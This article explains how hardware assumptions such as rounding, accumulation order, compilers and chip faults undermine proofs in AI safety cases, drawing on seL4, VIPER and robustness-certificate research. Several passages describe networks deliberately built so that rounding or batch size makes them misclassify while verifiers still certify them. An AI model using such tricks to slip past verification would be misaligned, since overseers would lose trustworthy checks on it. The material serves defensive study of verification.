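# Hardware assumptions in safety cases for AI systems

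## What a proof about an AI system assumes about its hardware

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For an AI system, some of that evidence can be mathematical, such as a proof that small changes to an image never change the label a classifier gives it. The proof is about a mathematical function, but people use a machine, usually a graphics processor (GPU) or a similar chip, that only approximates the function. The machine rounds most of the numbers it produces, splits the work among thousands of threads and occasionally makes outright errors. Hardware assumptions are the claims needed to apply a result about the function to the machine.

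Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives an example in which such an assumption is false. The network in it reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. A certifier (a program that checks whether the network's answer stays the same for every image within some distance of a given one) passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3. Its developers formally verified the certifier, and it computes in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. But its checks are valid only if the network makes none either. Murray ran the network in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and showed that 24 of the certificates were false by finding, for each, another image within 0.3 that the network labels differently.

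Murray had rigged the network so that the search would refute its certificates. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the effect again. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost perfectly. In 32-bit arithmetic the output layer makes rounding errors in proportion to the million, and the subtraction doesn't remove them. On three unmodified networks, the same search refuted no certificate at the usual distances, and a different search found failures only at distances of around a millionth or less. The certificates for those networks held up in practice, but only because the rounding errors happened to be tiny, which the certifier never checked.

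All of this ran on a laptop CPU, one operation at a time. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found similar failures on a GPU, an NVIDIA Titan RTX. They took 32 verified images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and adjusted the brightness until each was at the edge of what the verifier would accept. They then searched for a misclassified neighbour under five implementations of the same network, two on a CPU and three on the GPU, and found one in 82 of 320 attempts. On CIFAR-10 the three GPU implementations failed on 6, 7 and 25 of the 32 images, despite using the same weights on the same chip. The verifier itself used floating point, which partly explains the failures. An exact verifier would not have been enough to rule them out because, as Jia and Rinard point out, its results would hold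 only for a network that also runs exactly, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered exact arithmetic.

### Proofs and tests in a safety case

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aerospace, car makers and others followed. AI developers became interested in them around 2024. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" but says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

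In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose building a safety case in six steps. The third is to justify assumptions about the setting in which the system will run, before arguing anything about how the AI behaves. Their examples are that the model's weights are secure and that companies with access will follow the terms of service. Claims about hardware belong in the same step, but they are easy to leave out because few people think of correct addition by the hardware as an assumption.

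*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists behavioural test results and analysis that demonstrates a safety property among the usual kinds of evidence. A proof can cover every image within 0.3 of a given one, far more than anyone could test, but only for an idealised network. A test runs on the real machine, so its results include the effects of rounding, scheduling and everything else the chip does, without anyone having to describe them. However, those results cover only the inputs somebody tried, on the machine they used.

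Ordinary tests may not catch what the proof missed. Murray's rigged network scored 98.33% on the test set, compared with 98.40% for the original, so a reviewer who had both the proof and that accuracy figure would have had no reason to worry.

A proof's *hardware model* is the idealised description of the chip that the proof assumes, such as exact real arithmetic or rounding by a published standard. The proof's guarantee is conditional on the physical machine behaving as the hardware model describes, so the safety case needs a separate claim that it does, called the hardware premise.

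### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number is written in binary scientific notation, with a sign, a fixed number of significant bits and a power of two. Because the number of bits is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers get larger. In the 32-bit format, float32, neighbours just above 1 are about a ten-millionth apart, and neighbours just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) are 2 apart. When the true result of an operation falls between two neighbours, the hardware normally rounds it to the nearer one. If the result is exactly halfway, the hardware picks the neighbour whose last significant bit is 0.

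Numerical analysts describe one such operation, on numbers x and y, like this:

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u

Here ∘ is one of the four basic operations and fl(…) is the result the machine returns. The bound u, called the unit roundoff, is 2⁻ᵖ for a format with p significant bits. The small term η covers products and quotients very close to zero, where a relative bound no longer works. For addition and subtraction, η is zero. The formula holds only if no result overflows, meaning it exceeds the largest number the format can hold.

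| Format | Exponent bits | Significant bits (p) | Unit roundoff | Largest value | First whole number it cannot hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 16,777,217 |
| float16 | 5 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ | 65,504 | 2,049 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 257 |
| 8-bit, E4M3 | 4 | 4 | 2⁻⁴ | 448 | 17 |
| 8-bit, E5M2 | 5 | 3 | 2⁻³ | 57,344 | 9 |

Bfloat16 has the same range as float32 but less precision, while float16 is more precise than bfloat16 but has a smaller range. The 8-bit formats E4M3 and E5M2 are named for their numbers of exponent bits and stored fraction bits. Describing a format as "8-bit" is not specific enough for a safety case, because AMD's MI300 chips use variants of these formats in which the same bits represent different values.

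Rounding can break even simple properties of a function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use between layers. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In float32, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but when x increases by about three millionths, the result falls to roughly 0.93749994.

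Floating-point addition also lacks the associativity of real addition, so the way numbers are grouped can change their sum. This causes most of the trouble with parallel chips. For example, the true sum of 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ is 2. In float32, ((1 + 1) + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ gives 2, but (1 + (1 + 2²⁴)) − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 1 + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴.

- Left to right, 1 + 1 is 2, and 2 + 2²⁴ is 16,777,218, which float32 can hold. Subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 2.
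- Starting from 2²⁴, adding 1 gives 16,777,217, which float32 cannot hold. It is a tie, and it rounds back down to 2²⁴. The second 1 disappears in the same way, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0.
- Two workers might split the job, one adding 1 to 2²⁴ and the other adding 1 to −2²⁴. The first gets 2²⁴ and the second gets −16,777,215, which is exact. Together they make 1.

Every addition here followed the rounding rule exactly. The answers differ because of the *accumulation order*, the order and grouping in which a chip adds the terms of a sum.

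### How an accelerator divides the work

A GPU runs programs called kernels. Many threads run the same kernel at once, each on its own share of the data. NVIDIA's chips issue instructions to threads in groups of 32, called warps. Programmers group threads into blocks of one or more warps, and threads in the same block can share fast memory and wait for one another. The chip starts blocks as resources become available, in no guaranteed order.

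*Matrix units*, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, do most of the arithmetic in a large neural network. A single instruction multiplies two small matrices and adds the product to a third. The inputs are typically in a short format such as float16, and the running totals are in float32. NVIDIA's instruction manual does not specify the order in which the unit adds the products or how it rounds intermediate results.

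Google's TPUs also have matrix units, but they don't have warps. A TPU core passes numbers through a large square grid of multiply-and-add cells (128 by 128 in several generations), and the compiler schedules most of the work in advance. Less can therefore vary from run to run inside one TPU than inside a GPU, but a proof has to assume more about the compiler. When a sum spans several chips, the order of addition may again vary.

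### One multiplication, from file to chip

Suppose the first layer of a digit classifier turns 784 pixels into 512 neuron values. Each value is a sum of 784 products, and a proof in real arithmetic does not need to specify how they are added.

The multiplication first appears in a model file. A common format, ONNX, records that a matrix multiplication takes place and which weights it uses, but Manino and colleagues note that such files contain too little about the implementation to verify it. At this step, the proof assumes that the machine will use the weights used in the proof, in the same number format. Converting the weights to bfloat16 later produces a different network.

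A framework such as PyTorch then picks a library routine. The proof assumes that this routine multiplies and adds as the textbook definition does, in the precision the user asked for, but it may not. The GPU routine that did worst in Jia and Rinard's experiment uses the Winograd method, which rearranges a convolution to run faster but loses accuracy. PyTorch has a setting that lets NVIDIA chips cut float32 inputs to 11 significant bits before multiplying. Murray avoided TensorFlow, another framework, because its float32 path replaces the very smallest results with zero.

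Next, a compiler may fuse the multiplication with the steps after it, or turn a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. The proof has to allow for both optimisations, even though the second usually makes the result more accurate.

The kernel divides the 784 products among threads. Each thread writes a partial sum to memory, where other threads read it. This step assumes that no thread reads a partial sum before it has arrived and that the proof covers whatever order the partial sums are added in. If blocks of threads add their results directly to one shared total, that order depends on which block finishes first, so it can change between runs on the same chip.

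For NVIDIA hardware, a compiler then translates the kernel into PTX, a documented intermediate language. Another compiler, sometimes inside the driver, turns the PTX into machine code, for which NVIDIA publishes no full specification. Anyone who analyses the PTX assumes that this last translation is faithful and will still be faithful after the next driver update.

Finally, the chip executes the machine code. The proof assumes that this particular chip's circuits carry out each instruction correctly every time.

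Since so many of these choices affect the result, a hardware premise has to name a *configuration*, meaning everything that fixes how a model is computed, including the chip, firmware, driver, compiler, libraries, number formats, batch size (the number of inputs the machine handles together) and parallel layout. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that batch size can change a network's answers. Szász and colleagues added a neuron to an MNIST network whose weights, like the four numbers above, have a sum that depends on the order of addition, and wired it to scramble the network's answers. Under PyTorch on a GPU, the network scored 98.11% with batches of ten and 0.11% with batches of one. The attack was deliberate, but the changes of order it exploited also occur in ordinary software. *TAO* (2025), which describes a protocol for checking neural-network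 results to within a tolerance, likewise traces varying results in deployed systems to order-dependent sums, fused kernels and the scheduler.

### Five kinds of assumption

The assumptions along this path sort into five kinds.

1. Arithmetic: every operation, including those inside a matrix unit, rounds and overflows as the hardware model describes.
2. Memory ordering: a thread that reads what another thread wrote gets a value that the chip's memory model (its rules for shared memory) permits, and the kernel is correct under those rules.
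3. Scheduling: the order, batching and timing of the work change the result by no more than the proof allows.
4. Translation: the compilers between the model and the machine code preserve whatever the proof relied on.
5. Freedom from faults: the chip is not broken.

Rounding error in a sum can be bounded using the unit roundoff u and the length of the sum, so it will not change a network's answer if the network gives that answer by a wide enough margin. But a margin offers little protection against a thread that reads memory too early, which may pick up any number, or against a flipped exponent bit, which can turn a small value into an enormous one.

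The last kind also needs different evidence from the rest, and it is easy to confuse with the first. Suppose a matrix unit drops some low bits that the hardware model keeps. The mistake is in the model, not the hardware, and every chip of that type behaves the same way on every run. Testing one healthy chip is then enough to find the error, given well-chosen inputs and a trusted reference to compare against, and testing ten thousand more would add almost nothing.

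A proof's hardware model can describe the chip design correctly while one chip among thousands multiplies wrongly, perhaps only when hot or only for certain operands, and raises no error signal. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Carefully studying one good chip would not reveal such faults in others, so a safety case needs failure rates from large fleets, screening of the chips in service, or a second computation to check the first.

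Running a job on two chips of the same type and comparing the answers is a good way to catch a defective chip. It can't detect an error in the proof's hardware model, because two healthy chips will agree with each other even though both differ from the proof. Disagreement doesn't always mean a chip is faulty, since a change in accumulation order can also make healthy chips give different answers.

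## Stating the proved result and the hardware premise as separate claims

In Murray's rigged network, the proof was correct and the assumption about the arithmetic was false. That kind of error is easier to find if the safety case states the two separately:

1. Proved result: every behaviour that the hardware model allows has property P.
2. Hardware premise: in configuration C, the machine behaves only in ways that the hardware model allows.
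3. Conclusion: in configuration C, everything the machine does has property P.

For a classifier, a behaviour is an input and the machine's answer to it. For a kernel whose threads share memory, it is a whole sequence of reads and writes. Let M be the set of behaviours the model allows, R the set the machine can produce in configuration C, and P the set with the wanted property. The argument is that M ⊆ P and R ⊆ M, so R ⊆ P.

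A proof checker can confirm that M ⊆ P, but it cannot confirm the hardware premise, R ⊆ M, because R depends on a physical object. A single result outside M refutes the premise, while results inside M only make it more credible, however many there are.

If a premise is false, the proof no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. For example, the certificates for Murray's unmodified networks held in practice even though those networks also round their arithmetic.

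The proved result can also be true only because the rules in the hardware model contradict each other. A prover can derive any property from contradictory rules, including the one the developer wanted. For example, no machine can add 1 to 2²⁴ and obey both "every addition is exact" and "every result is a float32 number". A simple safeguard is to produce one concrete run that obeys every rule in the model.

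### Choosing how much the hardware model allows

A looser hardware model allows more behaviours, which makes the premise easier to support but the property harder to prove. For example, in single precision with default rounding, the sum of 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the order of addition. A model that allows any order is easier to support than one that fixes the order, but the proof must then cover all three results.

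| Hardware model | Results it allows | What someone must show about the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 2 | It never rounds |
| float32, rounding to nearest, adding left to right | 2 | It rounds to nearest and always adds in this order |
| float32, rounding to nearest, any order and grouping | 0, 1 or 2 | It rounds to nearest |
| float32, rounding to either neighbour, any order and grouping | 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 | It never skips past a neighbouring number when it rounds |

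Suppose a classifier picks its label by whether this sum is greater than zero. A developer can prove that the sum is positive under the two tighter models. If the model allows any order, the sum can be 0 and the proof fails. The weaker property "the sum is not negative" holds under all four models.

A driver update that changes the accumulation order would falsify the premise that the hardware adds from left to right, but not the premise that it may add in any order. Computer Things, a newsletter about software, describes the same tradeoff for ordinary programs: a prover can do without most assumptions about the environment, but dropping each one makes the proof harder. At the extreme, a hardware model that allows any result is satisfied by every machine, including a broken one, so nothing useful follows from it.

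It therefore makes sense for the hardware model to allow a wider range of behavior where evidence about the machine is poor, as it often is for accumulation order, and a narrower range where the evidence is good.

### Fetzer's objection

In the late 1980s, computer scientists debated whether the step from model to machine makes program verification impossible. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which are causal models of those structures. He concluded that a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance by proof was "not even a theoretical possibility".

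In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous." They accused him of attacking a straw man, since he had cited nobody who claimed that a proof gives an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. Fetzer replied that the work he had cited by Hoare and Dijkstra contained the idea, if not the phrase. He then distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but isn't conclusive.

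That distinction is close to the two-claim form. M ⊆ P is conclusive but is not about a physical system, while R ⊆ P is about a physical system and is only as certain as the hardware premise. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless. He said he objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

Ladkin (2019) gives a short refutation in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification, and if the specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, one step of logic proves that any program meets it, including one running on real hardware. This does refute the claim that such verification is "impossible", but it works by choosing a property so weak that the proof needs no premise about the machine. A safety case needs properties that a machine could violate.

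Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the objection has force only against someone who thinks a proof makes testing unnecessary. He points out that physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models, and that the results predict how planets move well enough to be useful.

Engineers design a chip to follow rules they wrote down beforehand, so a model of a chip has an advantage over a model of the weather. But it is risky to infer how a digital machine will behave on one input from how it behaved on similar ones. Paulson contrasts a test drive, which tells an experienced motorist a good deal about conditions he hasn't tried, with a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A few successful multiplications are weak evidence for a premise about all multiplications, unless somebody also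 knows how the multiplier works.

### The VIPER chip

Both sides in that exchange cited Avra Cohn as a careful authority. Cohn, at Cambridge, had worked on proofs about VIPER, a microprocessor that Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) designed for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. Cullyer's reasons for building a new chip, given in *Hardware integrity*, were that makers of commercial microprocessors documented their instruction sets imprecisely and changed a chip's internal design and even its external behaviour while it was on sale.

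RSRE described VIPER at several levels of detail. The top level showed how each instruction affected the memory and the visible registers. Below it, the "major state" level broke each instruction into a sequence of events, and the "block" level showed the processor's units and the signals between them. The layout of the logic gates came next, and then the physical chip.

Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* describes how far the VIPER proofs went. She had proved that the major state level agreed with the top level, but both levels represented the arithmetic unit by the same expression, so the proof did not show that VIPER could add. At the block level she had derived the effect of every instruction, assuming that nobody reset the chip partway through and that it didn't time out, but she had not finished comparing those effects with the top level. As far as she knew, nobody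 had formally proved anything at or near the gate level, although one of the designers had checked the gates with a simulation method.

VIPER's promotional material meanwhile offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

Cohn objected that nobody can prove anything about a chip, or about what its designers intended. A proof connects two descriptions, and either can be wrong. She had found minor errors in the top two levels of VIPER's specification that the manufactured chips didn't have, apparently because the manufacturer had worked from different design documents. The proof therefore applied only loosely to the chips. She had also swapped two signal lines in her first formal version of the block diagram, and derived plausible results from it before noticing the mistake by chance.

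Windley (1990) relayed a press report that the first commercial user, an Australian company developing railway signals and crossing controls, was threatening legal action for misrepresentation. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, traced the controversy to a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. But even if everyone had accepted Cohn's meaning of the word, the advertisement would have claimed a finished proof when she had only part of one, and it gave no separate evidence that the chips matched the descriptions.

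Cohn proposed that anyone who calls a chip verified should list the features the proof leaves out, the most detailed level it reaches and the conditions it assumes. The formal theorem states those conditions in its "if" part, but summaries for customers tend to omit them, and a safety case can do the same.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

AI researchers have taken up the same dispute. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to. The paper states that the guarantee is relative to the world model. A hardware model is the part of a world model that describes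 the chip.

Critics object that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or society, or could measure the starting conditions even with one. They argue that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body. This objection is serious for guarantees about pathogens but much weaker for guarantees about processors, because a chip's designers know its rules and its operator loads the starting state.

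For some processors, part of the premise can itself be proved. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* reports on a proof for CHERIoT-Ibex, a small open-source processor for embedded devices. Researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and the company lowRISC checked that, for any stream of instructions, the design performs the same memory operations as its formal specification. Other evidence is still needed to show that each manufactured chip matches the design. An outsider can't produce such a proof for an NVIDIA GPU, because NVIDIA's public documents don't specify enough of its behaviour.

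Another criticism, which applies fully to chips, is that even a flawless proof doesn't establish that the machine it describes is the one in use. Someone who uses a model over the internet usually can't see which chip, driver or batch size produced an answer, and Szász and colleagues' sabotaged network shows that batch size alone can matter. Only the operator, or an auditor the operator lets in, can supply that part of the premise.

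Defenders of the programme answer that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can put an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value, and a proof built on it is sound as long as the true temperature stays below that bound. Dalrymple and colleagues call this conservative over-approximation, and it again requires that R ⊆ M. Accumulation order is a nearly ideal case, because the any-order model in the table doesn't need to predict which order the chip will use.

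A model that covers hardware faults such as a flipped exponent bit has to allow enormous errors, and very few useful properties hold under errors that large. The alternative is to leave the fault out of the model and bound its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version of this bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is one run of a network and ε is one in a billion, the bound is 99.9% over a million runs and about 37% over a billion.

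The formula suits rare, random faults but not a mistake in the hardware model, such as keeping low bits that the matrix unit drops. With such a mistake, ε is zero for inputs that the missing bits don't affect and one for the rest. Uncertainty about whether the model contains such a mistake doesn't grow with each run.

Separating the two claims shows why a system with a proved guarantee can still benefit from monitoring while it runs, which some critics say would be pointless if the guarantee were real. A monitor adds nothing to the proof of M ⊆ P, but it can catch a violation of the premise R ⊆ M. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors would check whether the assumptions in the world model still hold and switch to a backup if not. A monitor on a chip could detect a value outside the range the model allows, but it would miss a wrong value inside that range unless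 something recomputed the answer.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to state premises, but it isn't evidence that any particular premise is true. They note that attackers have already broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. Their long-term answer is to build up from simple components, including microprocessors with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications. Nobody offers an AI accelerator with such a proof, so for now the hardware premise has to rest on ordinary evidence.

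### How seL4 states its assumptions

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, have a machine-checked proof that reaches down to its C code and, on some processor types, to the binary. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* they list what it depends on. Four of the items concern hardware:

- Nobody has tampered with the hardware, it works as the formal model predicts, and it runs within its operating conditions.
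- The caches, including the one that stores address translations, work as advertised. The assembly code that manages them is correct, and they have no effect on the kernel's behaviour.
- Only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly. Any other device that can do so is either absent or doesn't misbehave, for instance by overwriting the kernel.
- For the proof of confidentiality alone, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak.

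The developers write that they know the last of these assumptions is false. The model leaves out timing, so a program might learn a secret from how long an operation takes. They keep the proof but limit its conclusion to the channels in the model. They also attach the assumption to the one theorem that needs it, so readers who care only about whether the kernel functions correctly can ignore it.

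They are just as frank about virtual memory, the mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's data. The proof depends on a handwritten list of conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally, and the proof checker would not detect a missing condition.

The hardware premise needs precise wording. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, used to assume hardware "working according to specification", but now assumes that it works "as the formal model predicts". A chip can meet its maker's specification and still depart from the model, because specifications leave some details open. For example, a GPU that adds numbers in an unexpected order still meets a specification that doesn't mention the order. Under the older wording, the argument also needs the claim that M includes everything the specification permits.

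seL4's list has become shorter over time. On the processor types where the proof reaches the binary, the developers no longer need to trust the compiler, provided that the user builds the kernel with the right settings. Proof coverage also varies with the platform and configuration, and seL4 publishes a list of the verified ones. And the team still tests. Gerwin Klein, one of the kernel's developers, told Paulson that they test code whose correctness the proof merely assumes, configurations outside the proof, timing, and whether the verified interface is the one they meant to build.

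seL4 is a far easier case than an AI accelerator. Its developers could read the assembly code they had to trust, all 340 or so lines of it on ARM. A team that uses an NVIDIA chip has to trust a driver and libraries many times larger, much of which it can't read.

### A record for each premise

A safety case can list its hardware premises as short records. Each record needs the premise's exact wording, the configuration it covers, the evidence for it, the type of evidence (vendor document, test, measurement or bare assumption), what would refute the premise, and who is responsible for it.

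seL4's assumption about memory access makes a good example, because a GPU is precisely a device that can read and write memory directly. Suppose a delivery robot steers with a neural network on a GPU, and seL4 on the same board keeps the emergency-stop program apart from everything else. The GPU is present, so the team must argue that it doesn't misbehave. seL4's developers say that the drivers of such devices must be formally verified for the proof to carry over. No verified driver exists for this GPU, so the team relies on the board's IOMMU, a circuit that limits which addresses a device can reach. The robot and the evidence in this record are invented.

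| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | The GPU never writes to memory that belongs to the seL4 kernel or to the emergency-stop program. |
| Configuration | Board revision B; the GPU firmware and driver versions in the release file; one seL4 release with its build settings; IOMMU switched on at boot, before the GPU starts. |
| Vendor document | The board manual says that all memory requests from the GPU pass through the IOMMU. |
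| Test | Engineers made the GPU attempt 100,000 writes to forbidden addresses on each of three boards. The IOMMU blocked all of them. |
| Measurement | None. |
| Bare assumption | The code that sets up the IOMMU is correct in cases the test didn't reach, and the GPU has no undocumented path around the IOMMU. |
| What would refute it | One forbidden write that reaches memory, or a notice from the vendor that describes a way around the IOMMU. |
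| Responsible | The platform engineer, by name, who must approve the record again after any change to the configuration. |

The unsupported assumptions are the weakest part of this entry. Because they are listed, a reviewer can ask for an inspection of the set-up code, or for an emergency stop that shares no memory with the GPU. If the entry had read only "memory isolation: tested", the reviewer would have had no reason to ask for either.

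The team deliberately limited the premise to the claim that certain writes never happen. Assuming that the GPU driver is correct would be enough for the proof, but nobody could support that assumption with evidence. The narrower premise can hold even if the GPU's results are completely wrong, so a claim that the robot steers well would need its own premises and records.

### Hardware premises in AI safety cases

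The published frameworks for AI safety cases have room for such records, for instance where Clymer and colleagues ask developers to justify assumptions about the setting, but their examples are about other things. Dalrymple and colleagues come closer, since they define a guaranteed safe system as one that includes its hardware. For an AI that manages a data centre, they put "cryptographically secured hardware" in the world model. That addresses who can use the machines, but not whether the machines' calculations match the assumptions used in verification.

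No frontier developer appears to have published a list of assumptions like seL4's about the chips that run its models. One likely reason is that these companies have few theorems to attach such a list to. Dalrymple and colleagues observed in 2024 that they rely mainly on independent testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) before releasing a model. Anyone who states a theorem has to write down some assumptions in its "if" part. A test report has no equivalent part, so whoever writes the safety case has to add the assumption that users will get their answers from a machine that computes as the tested one did.

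## Accounting for rounding in proofs about neural networks

The certificates described so far are called robustness certificates. Each one is a claim that the network gives every input within a radius ε of an input x the same label as x. A verifier, or certifier, is *sound* if all its certificates are true and *complete* if it certifies every robust input. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that never certifies anything is sound.

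A certificate's truth can depend on how the network does its arithmetic, so Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier has *theoretical soundness* if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact real arithmetic. It has *practical soundness* if they hold for every output the network can produce in its deployed configuration. One input can have several possible outputs because the accumulation order may vary between runs.

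In 2020, Jia and Rinard published the first experiments that systematically tried to make verifiers give wrong answers, which had previously been seen only occasionally on large benchmarks. Their main target was a complete verifier, which is designed to certify a property whenever it is true and never when it is false. They also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier that overestimates how much a network's output can vary. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but, because of this overestimate, none of the borderline versions. When Jia and Rinard could choose the network as well as the image, they produced wrong answers from CROWN too.

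Jia and Rinard reject the idea of accounting for rounding errors by verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the size of the errors depends on the weights and nothing connects the safety margin to it.

### Interval bounds follow one order

Many verifiers handle rounding with interval arithmetic, storing a lower and an upper bound for each quantity instead of a single number. After every addition, the verifier rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact result stays between them.

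Consider again the four numbers 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, whose exact sum is 2, this time with float32 intervals:

- From left to right, every running total is a float32 number. Nothing needs rounding, and the final interval contains only the number 2.
- Starting from 2²⁴, the first 1 widens the interval to [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] and the second widens it to [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 4]. Subtracting 2²⁴ leaves [0, 4].

Both intervals contain the exact answer, so both are theoretically sound. But a chip that starts from 2²⁴ returns 0, which the first interval excludes.

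Szász and colleagues prove that if the verifier adds in the same order as the chip, with the same format and rounding, its interval always contains the chip's result. If the chip may use any order, then for some sums the verifier's interval can miss a possible result, depending on the order the verifier follows. The verifier could avoid this by using the order that gives the smallest result for its lower end and the order that gives the largest for its upper end. However, sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the smallest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these extreme orders is NP-hard, because a very similar problem is. This would mean that no known method is fast on every large case.

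More elaborate verifiers track formulas instead of plain intervals, which gives tighter bounds on large networks. But for a simple sum of constants, they also evaluate intervals in their own order, so they have the same gap.

The sabotaged network described earlier, whose accuracy depended on the batch size, was one of five that Szász and colleagues built to test this. Its accuracy in eight configurations is below. Flux is a machine-learning library for the Julia language.

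| Library | Batch size | Accuracy on CPU | Accuracy on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux | 1 | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Changing just the library, the processor or the batch size can switch the network from one behaviour to the other. Another network switched behaviour when its arithmetic changed from 64-bit to 32-bit.

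They then ran eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on the first 100 test images. Every set-up caught the easiest of three order-dependent networks, and four caught the second. None caught the third or the network that depended on the number format, so by this test no verifier was practically sound.

The third network never misbehaved in any of the eight configurations they tried. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because it is very hard to list the orders that a complicated system might use. That is reasonable if the verifier's users could run the network anywhere. A safety case that names one configuration could instead rest on evidence that the dangerous order never occurs there. The failure on number formats is harder to dismiss, since people routinely verify a network in 64-bit arithmetic and run it in 32-bit.

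### A bound that holds for every order

Numerical analysts have a bound on the rounding error of a sum that doesn't depend on the order. Suppose a chip multiplies n weights by n inputs and adds up the products. Each product goes through at most n roundings, one when the chip forms it and at most n − 1 as the chip adds it to the others. Each rounding changes a value by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is the unit roundoff. It follows that

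|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γₙ × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

with γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1. When nu is less than 1, γₙ is at most nu/(1 − nu), which is the form most textbooks give. The bound assumes that nothing overflows, and it needs a tiny extra term for products very close to zero.

The bound on the rounding error is proportional to the sum of the products' absolute values. If large positive and negative products nearly cancel, the bound can be much larger than the sum of the products.

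For a sum of 4,096 products, the bound depends heavily on the format in which the chip keeps the running total:

| Format of the running total | nu | γₙ | Largest error if the products' sizes total 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | about 0.00024 | about 0.00024 | about 0.024 |
| float16 | 2 | about 6.4 | about 640 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | about 8.6 million | about 860 million |

The textbook formula does not apply in the last two rows, because its denominator is negative. The exact form of γₙ is still valid there, but the bound it gives is too loose to be useful. If the absolute values of the products total 100, the exact sum is between −100 and 100, so a guarantee that the computed sum is within 640 of it does not help.

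These bounds are worst cases, and errors usually cancel to some extent, but errors in 16-bit totals can still be large. For example, a left-to-right sum of 4,096 ones stops at 2,048 in float16, which can't represent 2,049, and at 256 in bfloat16, which can't represent 257. Adding the ones in pairs, then adding those totals in pairs, and so on gives exactly 4,096 in both formats.

Matrix units typically keep their totals in float32 even when the weights have 16 bits, so the first row of the table often applies to networks with 16-bit weights, provided that the unit rounds as the formula assumes.

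### Adding rounding to the margin check

Murray uses this bound to turn a fast check for exact arithmetic into one that also covers rounding. Suppose a digit classifier scores an image at 5 for the digit 7 and at 3 for the digit 1. The *margin* between the two is 2. The certifier also has a *Lipschitz constant* L for this margin, which means that changing the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. It derives L from the most that each layer's weights can stretch a change in that layer's input. The original check, which it repeats for every competing digit, is

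margin at x > L × ε

If L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5. It stays above zero for every image within ε, so the image passes.

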